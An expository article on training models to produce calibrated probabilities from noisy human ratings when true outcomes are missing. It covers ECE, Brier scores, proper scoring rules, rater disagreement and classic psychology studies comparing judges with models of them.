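# Learning calibrated probability estimates from noisy human ratings without ground truth

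## Probability ratings, calibration and missing outcomes

People can state how likely a claim is to be true without knowing whether it is true. For example, Mitt Romney said in a 2012 interview that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the size of the state's government and not just slowed its growth. Suppose five people read this and write down 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and nobody checks the state's accounts. Each number is a *probability rating*, a person's estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely a claim is to be true. The *outcome* is whether the claim is actually true, recorded as 1 for true and 0 for false, and here it is missing. Researchers still train models on such ratings because ratings are easy to collect and outcomes often are not. The trained model can be more accurate than the people who supplied the ratings, because fitting many ratings averages out the random differences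 between them, but it keeps the errors those people share.

The Romney claim is an example from Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the web page of a project that collected ratings of this kind. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes the data, in which 594 people gave 7,974 ratings to 1,769 statements by American politicians and journalists. Each *rater* (a person who supplies ratings or labels) gave a first rating within 30 seconds, could revise it during the next 90, and then had another 360 seconds and a search engine for a final one. Professional fact-checkers had already ruled on every statement, and without their rulings the data would contain only the ratings.

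### Calibration, sharpness and scores

With outcomes in hand, it is easy to say what good ratings look like. A person's ratings have *calibration to outcomes* if, among the claims she gives probability p, a share p turns out true. Of 50 claims that she rates 0.9, 45 should be true. The usual measure of the shortfall is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the claims into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, giving each bin b a weight in proportion to its number of claims:

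$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average stated probability}_b - \text{share true}_b\bigr|$$

If 45 of 50 claims rated 1.0 are true and 15 of 50 claims rated 0.1 are true, the gaps between the rating and the fraction true are 0.1 and 0.2, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.15.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, averaged over all claims, so lower is better. A rating of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, while a rating of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

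*Sharpness* is how far the stated probabilities spread from the base rate, the share of claims that are true. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and events. So anyone can measure the sharpness of the ratings of Romney's claim and others like it, but nobody can measure their calibration to outcomes until somebody checks whether the claims are true.

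Calibration cannot be the only aim, as an example shows. Suppose that 60 of 100 claims are true, 45 of the first 50 and 15 of the last 50, and that three people rate the claims differently.

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every claim | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for the first 50, 0.3 for the rest | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 for the first 50, 0.1 for the rest | 0.15 | 0.175 |

Someone who always answers with the base rate of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones. Weather forecasts that only repeat the historical average for the date have the same problem, and Gneiting and Raftery describe them as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness. The overconfident person in the last row has the worst ECE of the three but a better Brier score than the person who repeats the base rate, because her ratings separate the two groups. Repeating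 the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.24. Separating the groups lowers it by 0.09, and her overconfidence raises it by 0.025. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe the aim as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration has to be the constraint because sharpness alone would favour the overconfident person, whose ratings are the sharpest.

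Raters do give the uninformative answer of 50%. In a pilot with paid crowd workers, Evans and colleagues found it hard to design a payment that would encourage honest effort instead of 50% on every question without also tempting people to look up answers where the rules forbade it. They used volunteers for the main experiment.

How raters are scored also affects what they report. Suppose a rater thinks the probability of an event is 0.7. If she reports p, her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest at p = 0.7, and a report of 0.9 would raise it from 0.21 to 0.25. A *proper scoring rule* is one whose expected score is best when a rater reports her true probability, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The absolute difference between rating and outcome is not proper. Under it, an honest 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42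 and a report of 1.0 has only 0.30, so she can improve her expected score by exaggerating. The idea started with human experts. According to the short history in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), statisticians of the 1960s and 1970s thought of a score as a reward that would induce experts to state their judgements as probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery still write scores as rewards, where higher is better. Most later work minimises them, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and the Brier score here follows that convention.

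### Noise and bias

A person asked about Romney's claim on three days, far enough apart that she has forgotten her earlier answers, might say 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. If five people are asked once each, their answers might range from 0.5 to 0.9, as in the opening example. Both kinds of variation are *noise*, which means differences between ratings of the same item that average to zero over raters or occasions. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging.

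Measuring bias requires a reference value. Suppose that 40% of claims that look as plausible as Romney's are true, so that 0.4 would be the right rating. The five ratings average 0.7, so the bias is 0.3. Their mean squared distance from 0.4 is 0.11, which is the sum of the squared bias, 0.09, and the variance of the ratings around their own average, 0.02. Averaging over enough additional raters of the same sort would remove the 0.02 but not the 0.09.

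The ratings alone are enough to compute the 0.02 from noise. Computing the 0.09 from bias requires the 40% figure, which could only come from outcomes. Without outcomes, one can measure how much the noise shrinks but not how much bias remains.

Whether an error is noise or bias also depends on who else is rating. If a rater always rates politicians' claims 0.1 too high, her error is a bias when she is the only rater. It is part of the noise when there are many raters whose leanings cancel, but it may be bias if everyone in the pool votes for the same party. Distinguishing a rater's stable leaning from random variation in their ratings takes many ratings per person. Evans and colleagues had a median of five statements per rater, and they report that variation among people was hard to distinguish from noise.

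### Why the outcome may be missing

Often the outcome exists, but nobody will spend the time to find it. A reader needs only seconds to guess whether Romney's claim is true, but Ought estimates that one careful judgement takes up to five hours of research and deliberation. That is too long to label a training set of a million claims this way.

In other cases the outcome is not yet known. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, gives the example of a radiologist who says she is 70% confident that a scan shows a malignancy. A biopsy will eventually show whether there is one, but the only training label available today is her 70% rating.

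Sometimes there is no agreed way to settle the question. In *natural language inference*, a standard task for language models, people read a premise and say whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. One premise in a dataset called ChaosNLI describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the second sentence is "The woman is sewing." Of 100 people, 35 said that it follows, 34 that it contradicts the premise, and 31 that it does neither. Learning more about the woman would not help, because people disagree about what "sewing" covers and how strictly to read it. Ratings of philosophical arguments, discussed later, have the same problem, but worse.

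These cases overlap, because much of what a dataset records as an outcome is a rating by a more careful rater. For example, Evans and colleagues remark in a footnote that the fact-checkers' verdicts they used as ground truth are just especially slow judgements by experts.

### Three things a model may estimate

People may want a model trained on ratings to estimate any of at least three things: the chance that a claim is true, the distribution of answers in some population, or the judgement people would reach after long thought.

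*Calibration to raters* means that the stated probability of an answer matches the share of a rater population that would give it. If 80% of people believe a false claim, a model that states 0.8 is perfectly calibrated to raters, but 0.8 is a poor estimate of truth, with a Brier score of 0.64. A single miss is little evidence of poor calibration to outcomes, because even a model with perfect calibration to outcomes is wrong about a fifth of the claims it rates 0.8. Suppose instead that there are 100 claims, each believed by 80% of people, and only 10 are true. A model that states 0.8 for each has a calibration error of 0 towards raters and 0.7 towards outcomes. A model that states 0.1 for each has an error of 0.7 towards raters and 0 towards outcomes. No single number is calibrated to both here, however good the model is.

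The share might be different again after long thought. It might fall to 30% if most believers, but not all, changed their minds after an afternoon in a library. Evans and colleagues wanted to predict these slower judgements, using a few slow judgements and many fast ones from each person. In their data, the fast ratings were often 50% and moved up or down with time. The slow ratings were significantly more accurate, but the researchers had expected a larger difference and judged the dataset a poor test of the idea. The slow ratings also came after only six minutes with a search engine, which is a modest amount of thought.

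A proper score, such as the Brier score, rewards a model for predicting its labels well, whether they record real outcomes or the judgments of hurried raters. If the labels are ratings, the prediction that minimizes the expected Brier score is the average rating, which may differ from the probability of the outcome.

Even "what the raters think" is ambiguous, because different opinions can produce the same average rating. If everyone rates a claim 0.8, everyone leans towards true. If 80% rate it 1 and 20% rate it 0, the average is still 0.8, but a fifth of the raters reject the claim outright. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme compared two or three probability ratings per inference item with 100 votes per item. They converted the votes into a single score, which had a correlation of about 0.70 with the ratings.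 That is high enough to be useful but too low to treat the two as interchangeable. They also treat human uncertainty as a good surrogate for the "true label distribution", which conflates calibration to raters with calibration to outcomes.

### The dispute over calibration where people disagree

Benchmarks in language processing usually treat the majority vote as the correct answer, and researchers compute ECE against it. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can penalize a perfect prediction of the raters' votes. The paper uses part of ChaosNLI, whose items were chosen because an earlier panel of five had split over them, and considers a hypothetical predictor that gives the exact shares of the 100 votes for each item. This predictor's top answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence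 is only 75% because the raters disagree. Its ECE is therefore 0.25, which is worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained on the task.

They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by one fitted constant. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance instead of ECE. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. For a model that put 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the three answers to the loom item, in the order given above, it would be about 0.55. They call it a proper scoring rule, which is true only when there are enough votes to estimate the shares accurately. With one vote per item, a model does best by putting all its probability on the most popular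 answer, as with the absolute error described earlier. They do acknowledge that most datasets have too few votes per item, that careless rating looks like real disagreement, and that one pool of raters may hide several groups with different views.

Leznik proposes a smaller change for labels that are themselves probabilities. He keeps the ECE formula but replaces the share of true claims in each bin with the average label. Ordinary ECE compares averages within bins, so 100 scans rated 0.70, of which 70 prove malignant, show no error. Leznik therefore overstates his case against it when he says that it penalizes a model for stating 0.70 whenever a biopsy comes back negative. In his simulation, an error of about 0.115 remains however large the sample, because the labels are made by calling every probability above one half positive. A majority vote does the same thing, so this is the failure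 that Baan and colleagues found. If the labels come from overconfident radiologists, a model can reach zero error on Leznik's measure by being just as overconfident.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, also keep ECE, but compute it against a randomly drawn annotator's answer. In a toy dataset where annotators split 70 to 30 over one cluster of points, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut the ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against a random annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%. The usual correction can therefore improve the usual metric while making a model worse at representing its raters. They call a random annotator's answer the "true label", an unfortunate term because its definition doesn't depend on what is true.

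The objection to majority votes seems right for items like the loom, where the spread of answers is all there is to know. It applies only partly to Romney's claim, because the state's accounts either show a cut or they do not. A majority vote is a poor substitute for that outcome, but so is the full distribution of votes. The criticism by Baan and colleagues does not apply to ECE measured against real outcomes, though those outcomes are hard to get.

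Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that one set of probabilities should not represent both variation among people and the model's own uncertainty. If a model answers 0.5, a user cannot tell whether people are evenly split or the model is uncertain. Baan and colleagues would use the model's probabilities for the variation among people and train a separate component to predict when the model is wrong, though they admit that such a component is hard to test, partly because ground truth is hard to find.

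## How fitting noisy ratings averages out the noise

### The average rating as the best prediction

Suppose a model has to learn from ratings alone, and some claims look the same to it because they share every feature it uses. It must then give all of them one number, q. Write r for a rating of such a claim and m for the average of these ratings. This average is the *conditional mean*, so called because it covers only claims with the same input. If training minimizes the squared difference between q and r, the expected error has two parts:

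$$E[(r-q)^2] = (q-m)^2 + E[(r-m)^2]$$

The first part is zero when q = m. The second part is the scatter of the ratings around their average, which does not depend on q. The best prediction is therefore the conditional mean.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, leads to the same answer. Here the rating serves as a *soft label*, a training target that is a probability and not a single class, and the loss is

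$$-r\log q-(1-r)\log(1-q)$$

Averaging this over ratings replaces r with m, so the slope of the average loss is (q − m)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below m and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = m.

The argument so far does not depend on whether the claims are true. A model that has learned the conditional mean of the ratings is also calibrated to outcomes, even though it was trained on none, if the average rating of claims with a given input equals the share of them that are true. Otherwise, the model learns the raters' bias, such as the bias of 0.3 in the ratings of Romney's claim.

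The assumption is much harder to meet with votes than with probabilities. If every rater knows that a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true and votes yes because that is more than half, the average vote is 1.0. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related case, a language model trained on the answers of many experts. Cross-entropy training pulls the model towards the experts' average distribution over answers. If each expert is right 60% of the time, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and answers drawn at random from it are right no more often than the experts are. Always taking the most probable answer improves on the experts, but only if their errors are uncorrelated, because an error that most of them share becomes the most probable answer. Unbiased probability ratings don't need this step, because their average is already a better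 estimate than the individual ratings.

An example shows how much a model can gain by averaging out the noise in ratings. In a large set of claims, half are of a kind that is true with probability 0.7, and the other half are of a kind that is true with probability 0.3. Raters can tell the two kinds apart, but each rating is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal chance, whether or not the claim is true. Claims of the first kind are therefore rated 0.9 or 0.5, and claims of the second kind are rated 0.5 or 0.1.

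| Rating | Share of all ratings | Share of these claims that are true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 70% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 30% | 0.2 |

The raters' ECE is 0.10, and they look overconfident. Their expected Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.21 comes from the uncertainty about the claims and 0.04 from the noise. Always answering 0.5 would also give a score of 0.25, so the noise cancels out the raters' whole benefit from telling the two kinds of claims apart.

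A model that can tell the two kinds of claim apart learns the average rating of each, 0.7 or 0.3. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21. Someone who knew the outcomes could instead correct the ratings, replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 and every 0.1 with 0.3. That would also bring the ECE to 0, but the Brier score would fall only to 0.23, because half the ratings are 0.5 and no correction can separate the two kinds of claim that receive that rating.

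### Why noisy raters look overconfident

The raters in this example do not tend to exaggerate, since their ratings of the first kind of claim average the correct 0.7. They look overconfident only when we sort the claims by rating. The claims rated 0.9 are exactly those whose error happened to be upward, so the errors within that group do not cancel.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this idea to reconcile two bodies of psychological research. One had compared people's average rating with the objective probability and mostly found the ratings too cautious. The other had checked how many of the claims given a certain rating were true, and concluded that people were overconfident. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on which variable they held fixed. They then reproduced both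 results with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgements.

Extending the example to five kinds of claim produces both effects at once. The kinds are equally common and are true with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The noise is again 0.2 in either direction, but raters write 1 for anything above 1 and 0 for anything below 0. Claims rated 1.0 are true 90% of the time and claims rated 0.9 are true 70% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. But claims with a true probability of 0.9 get ratings of 1.0 or 0.7, an average of 0.85, which looks like underconfidence.

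Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, object that such reversals only show that someone has chosen a bad index. They prefer the oldest measure, in which people choose between two answers and their overconfidence is their average confidence minus the share they get right. This measure does not depend on which variable one holds fixed, but noise can still affect it. Suppose the raters in the first example say "true" above 0.5, "false" below it, and guess at exactly 0.5. Their average confidence is 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time, because the noise turns half their answers into guesses. Brenner and colleagues had students predict how other students answered a personality questionnaire, and found an average confidence of 72.1% and an accuracy of 59.6%. These figures resemble the example's by coincidence and don't prove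 that the students' errors were noise, but this measure alone cannot rule noise out.

A model fitted to noisy ratings would average out the part of people's overconfidence that comes from noise and learn the rest, so the size of that part matters. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, think that noise and other statistical effects explain most of the overconfidence on general-knowledge questions. Their error model closely fits the calibration curve of almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory. But a good fit only shows that such errors could have produced the curve. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, describe an analysis that suggests otherwise. People rated statements about the populations of American cities several times each, so the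 variation in a person's answers could be estimated directly. The great majority were still overconfident after a correction for this variation. That seems better evidence than a fitted curve, though it comes from one experiment with one kind of question.

### Three ways the averaging can fail

First, the noise has to average to zero given the input, not just over the whole dataset. If raters score claims by politicians they like 0.2 too high and claims by other politicians 0.2 too low, their average error may be zero, but a model that sees the politician's name will learn both errors.

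The ends of the scale also bias the average because, as Juslin and colleagues point out, errors there can only go inward. In the example with five kinds of claim, the model would learn 0.85 for claims that are true 90% of the time, even though the raters' underlying judgement was correct and the noise was symmetric until they had to write down a number on the scale. The log-odds scale has no ends, but noise on it has a similar effect, described later.

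A simulation by de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, probably shows this problem too. They drew points from two overlapping classes and estimated the centre of one class twice, once using each point's actual class and once using the exact probability that the point belonged to that class. The probabilities gave better estimates at every sample size, especially small ones. The researchers then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the probabilities and clipped the results to between 0 and 1. The noisy probabilities still helped when points were scarce, but with enough points the actual classes gave better estimates, by a wider margin when one class was rare. De Vries and Thierens explain, correctly, that many actual classes together supply the information in a soft label. But noise with a mean of zero would also average out with more points, while the error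 from clipping would not. For a point whose true probability is close to 0, clipping raises the average label to about 0.04, which is a large error if the class makes up only 1% of the data.

The second condition is that there are enough similar items. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of n ratings has a standard error of 0.2/√n, which is 0.1 for four claims and 0.02 for a hundred. The outcome of a claim with probability 0.7 has a variance of 0.21, while an unbiased rating in the example has a variance of 0.04, so it takes about five outcomes to estimate the probability as precisely as one rating does. This is why soft labels help most in small datasets.

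The model determines which claims count as similar, and therefore which ratings are averaged together. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of claim apart will average all the ratings and give every claim 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness. If a model instead treats every claim as unique, it cannot average ratings across claims.

The third condition is that the model must not memorize single ratings. A flexible model trained for long enough on one rating per claim can reproduce each 0.9 and each 0.5 exactly. Its error on the training ratings is then zero, but on those claims it has the same ECE (0.10) and Brier score (0.25) as the raters. If it rates a new claim by copying the rating of the most similar old one, its Brier score on new claims is also 0.25. Fresh ratings are enough to detect this, because the conditional mean has an expected squared error of 0.04 against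 a new rating, while a copied rating has an error of 0.08, which includes the noise of both ratings. A bias shared by the old and fresh ratings would still go undetected.

### More items or more ratings per item

A budget for 10,000 ratings could cover 10,000 claims rated once or 1,000 claims rated ten times. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyse this choice for yes-or-no votes in *How many labelers do you have?*. In their model, m raters vote on each of n items, and the chance of a yes is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the item's features, with the same weights for every rater. The relative sizes of the weights determine which items are more likely to get a yes than a no, and their overall size determines how confident the predictions are.

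If the fitted model has the right form and uses every vote, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), where n is the number of items and m is the number of votes per item. Only the total number of votes matters, so spending the budget on more items works as well as spending it on more votes per item. If the model has the wrong form, part of the error stops shrinking as m grows, and only more items reduce it. The model's confidence also settles at the wrong level, which neither more items nor more votes will correct.

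Fitting a model to each item's majority vote still gets the relative weights right, but their overall size grows roughly as the square root of m, the number of votes per item, which makes the model overconfident. For example, if 70% of raters would vote yes on an item, the majority of nine raters is yes about 90% of the time, so the model learns 0.9 instead of 0.7. It also learns the relative weights more slowly, needing about 16 times as many votes per item to halve the error, compared with four times when it uses every vote. One advantage of majority votes is that this slower improvement continues even if the model's form is wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore see some value in cleaned labels when nobody can model the voting correctly and only the classification matters. They use "calibration" throughout to mean calibration to raters, since their model contains only the raters' votes.

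Similar reasoning applies to probability ratings. Claims that look alike to the model usually still differ a little, so raters will give some of them higher averages than others. Call the variance of these differences v_item and the variance of a single rating around its claim's average v_noise. The variance of the learned average is then

$$\frac{v_{\text{item}}}{n}+\frac{v_{\text{noise}}}{nm}$$

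Collecting more ratings per claim reduces only the error from v_noise. Suppose v_item is 0.01, v_noise is 0.04, and the budget covers 1,000 ratings. Rating 1,000 claims once each gives a standard error of 0.007, while rating 100 claims ten times each gives 0.012. If extra claims are free, it is better for training to rate each claim once.

Collecting several ratings per claim still makes sense when the supply of claims is limited, as with a fixed archive of medical scans. Repeats are also needed to separate v_item from v_noise and to see whether a claim splits its raters into two groups. And if the aim is an accurate estimate for each rated claim, rather than a model that generalizes from them, one rating per claim is too few.

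### What raters know and the model does not

In the first example, the scatter in the ratings was pure noise, but some scatter comes from differences in what raters know. A rater who lived in Massachusetts while Romney was governor may have good reason to rate his claim higher or lower than others do, and a model given only the text has no access to that reason.

This need not harm calibration. Let x be what the model sees and s what a rater knows in addition, and suppose that she gives the correct probability in light of both. Then the average rating over everything that raters might know is

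$$E[r\mid x]=E\bigl[P(\text{true}\mid x,s)\mid x\bigr]=P(\text{true}\mid x)$$

The fitted model is therefore calibrated to outcomes for someone who knows only x, but it loses sharpness. Suppose the ratings in the first example instead reflect knowledge, so that claims rated 0.9 are true 90% of the time, those rated 0.5 are true 50% of the time, and those rated 0.1 are true 10% of the time. The model still learns 0.7 and 0.3 because the ratings themselves haven't changed.

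| Who gives the probability | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, if the scatter is noise | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Raters, if the scatter is knowledge | 0 | 0.17 |
| Fitted model, in either case | 0 | 0.21 |

The model does better than the raters in one case and worse in the other. With only one rating per claim and no outcomes, we can't determine from the data which case applies.

The equation also requires that each rater knows everything the model uses. A model that can tell individual claims apart and has many ratings of each can learn each claim's average rating, which combines the knowledge of many raters. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each rater has an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. A calibrated rater answers 0.7 if her clue suggests the claim is true and 0.3 if it suggests the claim is false. The average rating is then 0.58 for a true claim and 0.42 for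 a false one. With enough raters, a claim that averages 0.58 is almost certainly true, so the average is badly underconfident even though each rater is calibrated. *Extremizing*, which moves the average away from 0.5, can correct this, but the right amount depends on how much the raters' knowledge overlaps.

Ariely and colleagues averaged the probability ratings of 60 Swedish students on 120 questions, such as which of two cities lies further north. Individual students were fairly well calibrated. Averaging all 60 made calibration worse, raising the mean squared gap between the ratings and how often the statements were true from 0.009 to 0.056, because the averages were too close to 0.5. The averages were still more useful, since they fell on the right side of 0.5 for about 95% of statements, against 82% for individual students, and improved the Brier score from 0.174 to 0.142.

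Ariely and colleagues compared this with a task in which everybody had the same information. People learned to judge from a bone-density figure whether a skeleton was male, and the correct probability could be calculated from the figures they had seen. Individual ratings varied widely, but averages of 20 people's ratings were close to the correct probabilities. The variation was mostly noise, and averaging removed it without making the answers underconfident. The researchers warn that this good calibration was not guaranteed, since other experiments of this type had found biased averages.

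In the experiment on city populations, averaging two answers by the same person hardly changed the Brier score, from 0.252 to 0.250, while averaging answers by two different people lowered it to 0.234. Ariely and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on experts with different information than on more experts with the same information. This is good advice for someone using the averages for the items the experts rated. A model that has to rate new claims benefits less, because training averages out any expert knowledge that isn't reflected in the model's input, along with the noise.

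## Evidence that a model can do better than its raters

Psychologists were comparing human judges with models of those judges by the 1960s. Most of this research, old and new, measured how well the models ranked cases or how often they chose the right answer, and very little measured calibration.

### Models of clinicians

In *judgmental bootstrapping*, a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's judgements and then uses the formula instead of the expert. The method needs no outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested it on 29 clinical psychologists. To distinguish psychotic patients from neurotic ones, each had rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg ran a linear regression of the ratings on the 11 scores and used the resulting weights as the clinician's model. The regression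 did not use the patients' actual diagnoses.

The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. The difference is small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the clinician they were based on. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model still did better than the clinician in 72% of the comparisons.

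These correlations measure ranking, or roughly whether psychotic patients got higher ratings than neurotic ones. They wouldn't change if a clinician added 2 to every rating. The study also couldn't have measured calibration, because clinicians had to fit their ratings to the same bell-shaped distribution in each of seven groups of patients, even though the share of psychotic patients ranged from 37% to 64% across the groups.

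Goldberg explains the models' advantage with the *lens model equation*, which splits a clinician's correlation with the diagnoses into two parts:

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here R_s measures how closely a linear formula can reproduce the clinician's ratings, and R_e measures how closely the best linear formula can reproduce the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas. C is the correlation between what the formulas fail to explain in the ratings and what they fail to explain in the diagnoses. C is positive if the clinician knows something useful that a linear formula cannot express.

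The model of the clinician is itself a linear formula, so its correlation with the diagnoses is just G times R_e. Subtracting the clinician's correlation gives the model's advantage:

$$r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{clinician}} = G\,R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the gain from applying the same weights every time, without the boredom and fatigue that make a person's ratings vary. The second is the loss of whatever the clinician knew that those weights don't capture. For the typical clinician, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss a little under 0.05, which accounts for the model's advantage of 0.03.

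When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, however, the averages predicted the diagnoses slightly better than a linear model fitted to them (correlations of 0.35 and 0.33). Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency in the ratings, so fitting the model removed little more, and it still left out the clinicians' knowledge that a linear formula could not represent.

This last model is the closest to a modern one, because a linear regression on the pooled ratings would give the same weights. It beat the typical clinician (0.28) but not the best clinician (0.39) or the average of all 29 (0.35). However, it can rate a new patient without a clinician, whereas the average requires all 29 to rate each one. A formula fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so the clinicians' ratings were a poor substitute for the diagnoses.

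Later meta-analyses pooled many such studies. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) analyses the terms of the lens model equation for 249 tasks from about five decades of research. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) conclude that models are more accurate than both novices and experts. They also think that reviews underestimate this advantage unless they correct for flaws in the original studies, such as measurement error. Goldberg's result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to his clinicians. However, the lens model equation consists of correlations, so even a large number of these studies does not provide evidence about calibration.

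### Random weights do as well

A formula might beat an expert because it applies her knowledge without her lapses, or just because it is consistent. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) retracts his earlier argument for the first explanation. A year earlier, he had studied admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students, and a model of the committee had 0.25. Dawes had explained the difference by saying that the committee followed valid principles poorly and that the model extracted those principles.

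Dawes had asked a research assistant to generate 10,000 linear formulas for each task. The assistant chose the weights at random but kept the direction of each score's effect, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. Dawes also tried giving every score the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the right answer for five sets of judgements. In the last set, people learned to estimate a value that experimenters had calculated from the size, shape and greyness of an ellipse.

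| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
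| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the models of the judges in three of the five rows, and equal weights beat them in all five. Equal weights also beat the formula fitted to outcomes in three rows. Dawes attributes this to samples too small to estimate weights reliably. The admissions row calls for some caution because its outcome is another set of ratings, given only to students the committee had admitted. That restriction probably lowered the committee's correlation.

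Dawes's explanation is that a linear formula's predictions change little when its weights are somewhat wrong. An expert who knows which scores matter and in which direction will produce weights that are good enough, but so will many random draws. He was still reluctant to give up the idea that a model distils an expert's knowledge, and said only that the results may be just another case of linear formulas predicting better than people. His later article, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, discusses a case in which equal weights helped decide which bullet the Denver police should use.

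The objection is strong against the claim that bootstrapping captures expertise, at least for tasks like these, but weaker against training on probability ratings. Dawes's formulas started from a short list of scores, and everybody already knew whether a higher value of each score predicted a higher or lower outcome. No such list exists for the wording of a political claim, so a model has to learn from the ratings which features make a claim more plausible.

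Correlations also don't depend on the overall size of the weights, but calibration does. Suppose a formula predicts the *log-odds* of a claim, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Doubling every weight and the constant leaves the ranking of the claims unchanged but turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.84. Random weights provide no way to choose between these two probabilities. Probability ratings provide a scale, but it will be wrong if the raters share a tendency to exaggerate.

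### Averages of probability ratings

Ariely and colleagues did measure calibration to outcomes, though for averages of people's ratings and not for a fitted model. In their main results, described in the previous section, averaging made one group's ratings underconfident but left another's well calibrated. They had predicted this difference from two theorems, which both assume that a rater has some underlying confidence in a claim and reports it with random error.

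One theorem covers raters who rely on separate information. It assumes that the raters' confidence levels are independent of one another among true claims and among false claims, and that confidence and errors are symmetric around the middle of the scale. Under these assumptions, as the number of raters grows, their average approaches the same value above 0.5 for every true claim and one minus that value for every false claim, such as 0.58 and 0.42 in the earlier example. The average therefore separates true claims from false ones, but it does not approach 1 or 0.

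The other theorem covers raters who share the same underlying confidence and differ only by error. Their average converges to the expected rating for each claim. It becomes more informative as the noise disappears, but never more informative than the raters' shared knowledge. The average may or may not be calibrated, depending on how the raters turn their confidence into numbers. A model rating new claims is closer to this case because it also converges to an expected rating.

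Real raters fall somewhere between the two. The ratings of the 60 Swedish students had an average pairwise correlation of 0.40 even among true statements alone, so their information was not separate. Averaging still worked much as the first theorem predicts. Averages of six students' ratings fell on the right side of 0.5 for about 90% of statements, compared with 95% for all 60. Averaging all 60 improved the Brier score because better separation of true from false statements lowered it by 0.079, while worse calibration raised it by only 0.047.

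The results were much weaker when volunteers chose the questions as good tests of general knowledge. A single student was on the right side of 0.5 for 65% of the statements, and the average of 60 students was for only 75%. The ratings were less correlated than before, at 0.30, which should have made averaging more effective. Ariely and colleagues suspect that choosing questions to test people creates shared errors that a correlation does not detect. If so, a low correlation between raters is poor evidence that their errors will cancel.

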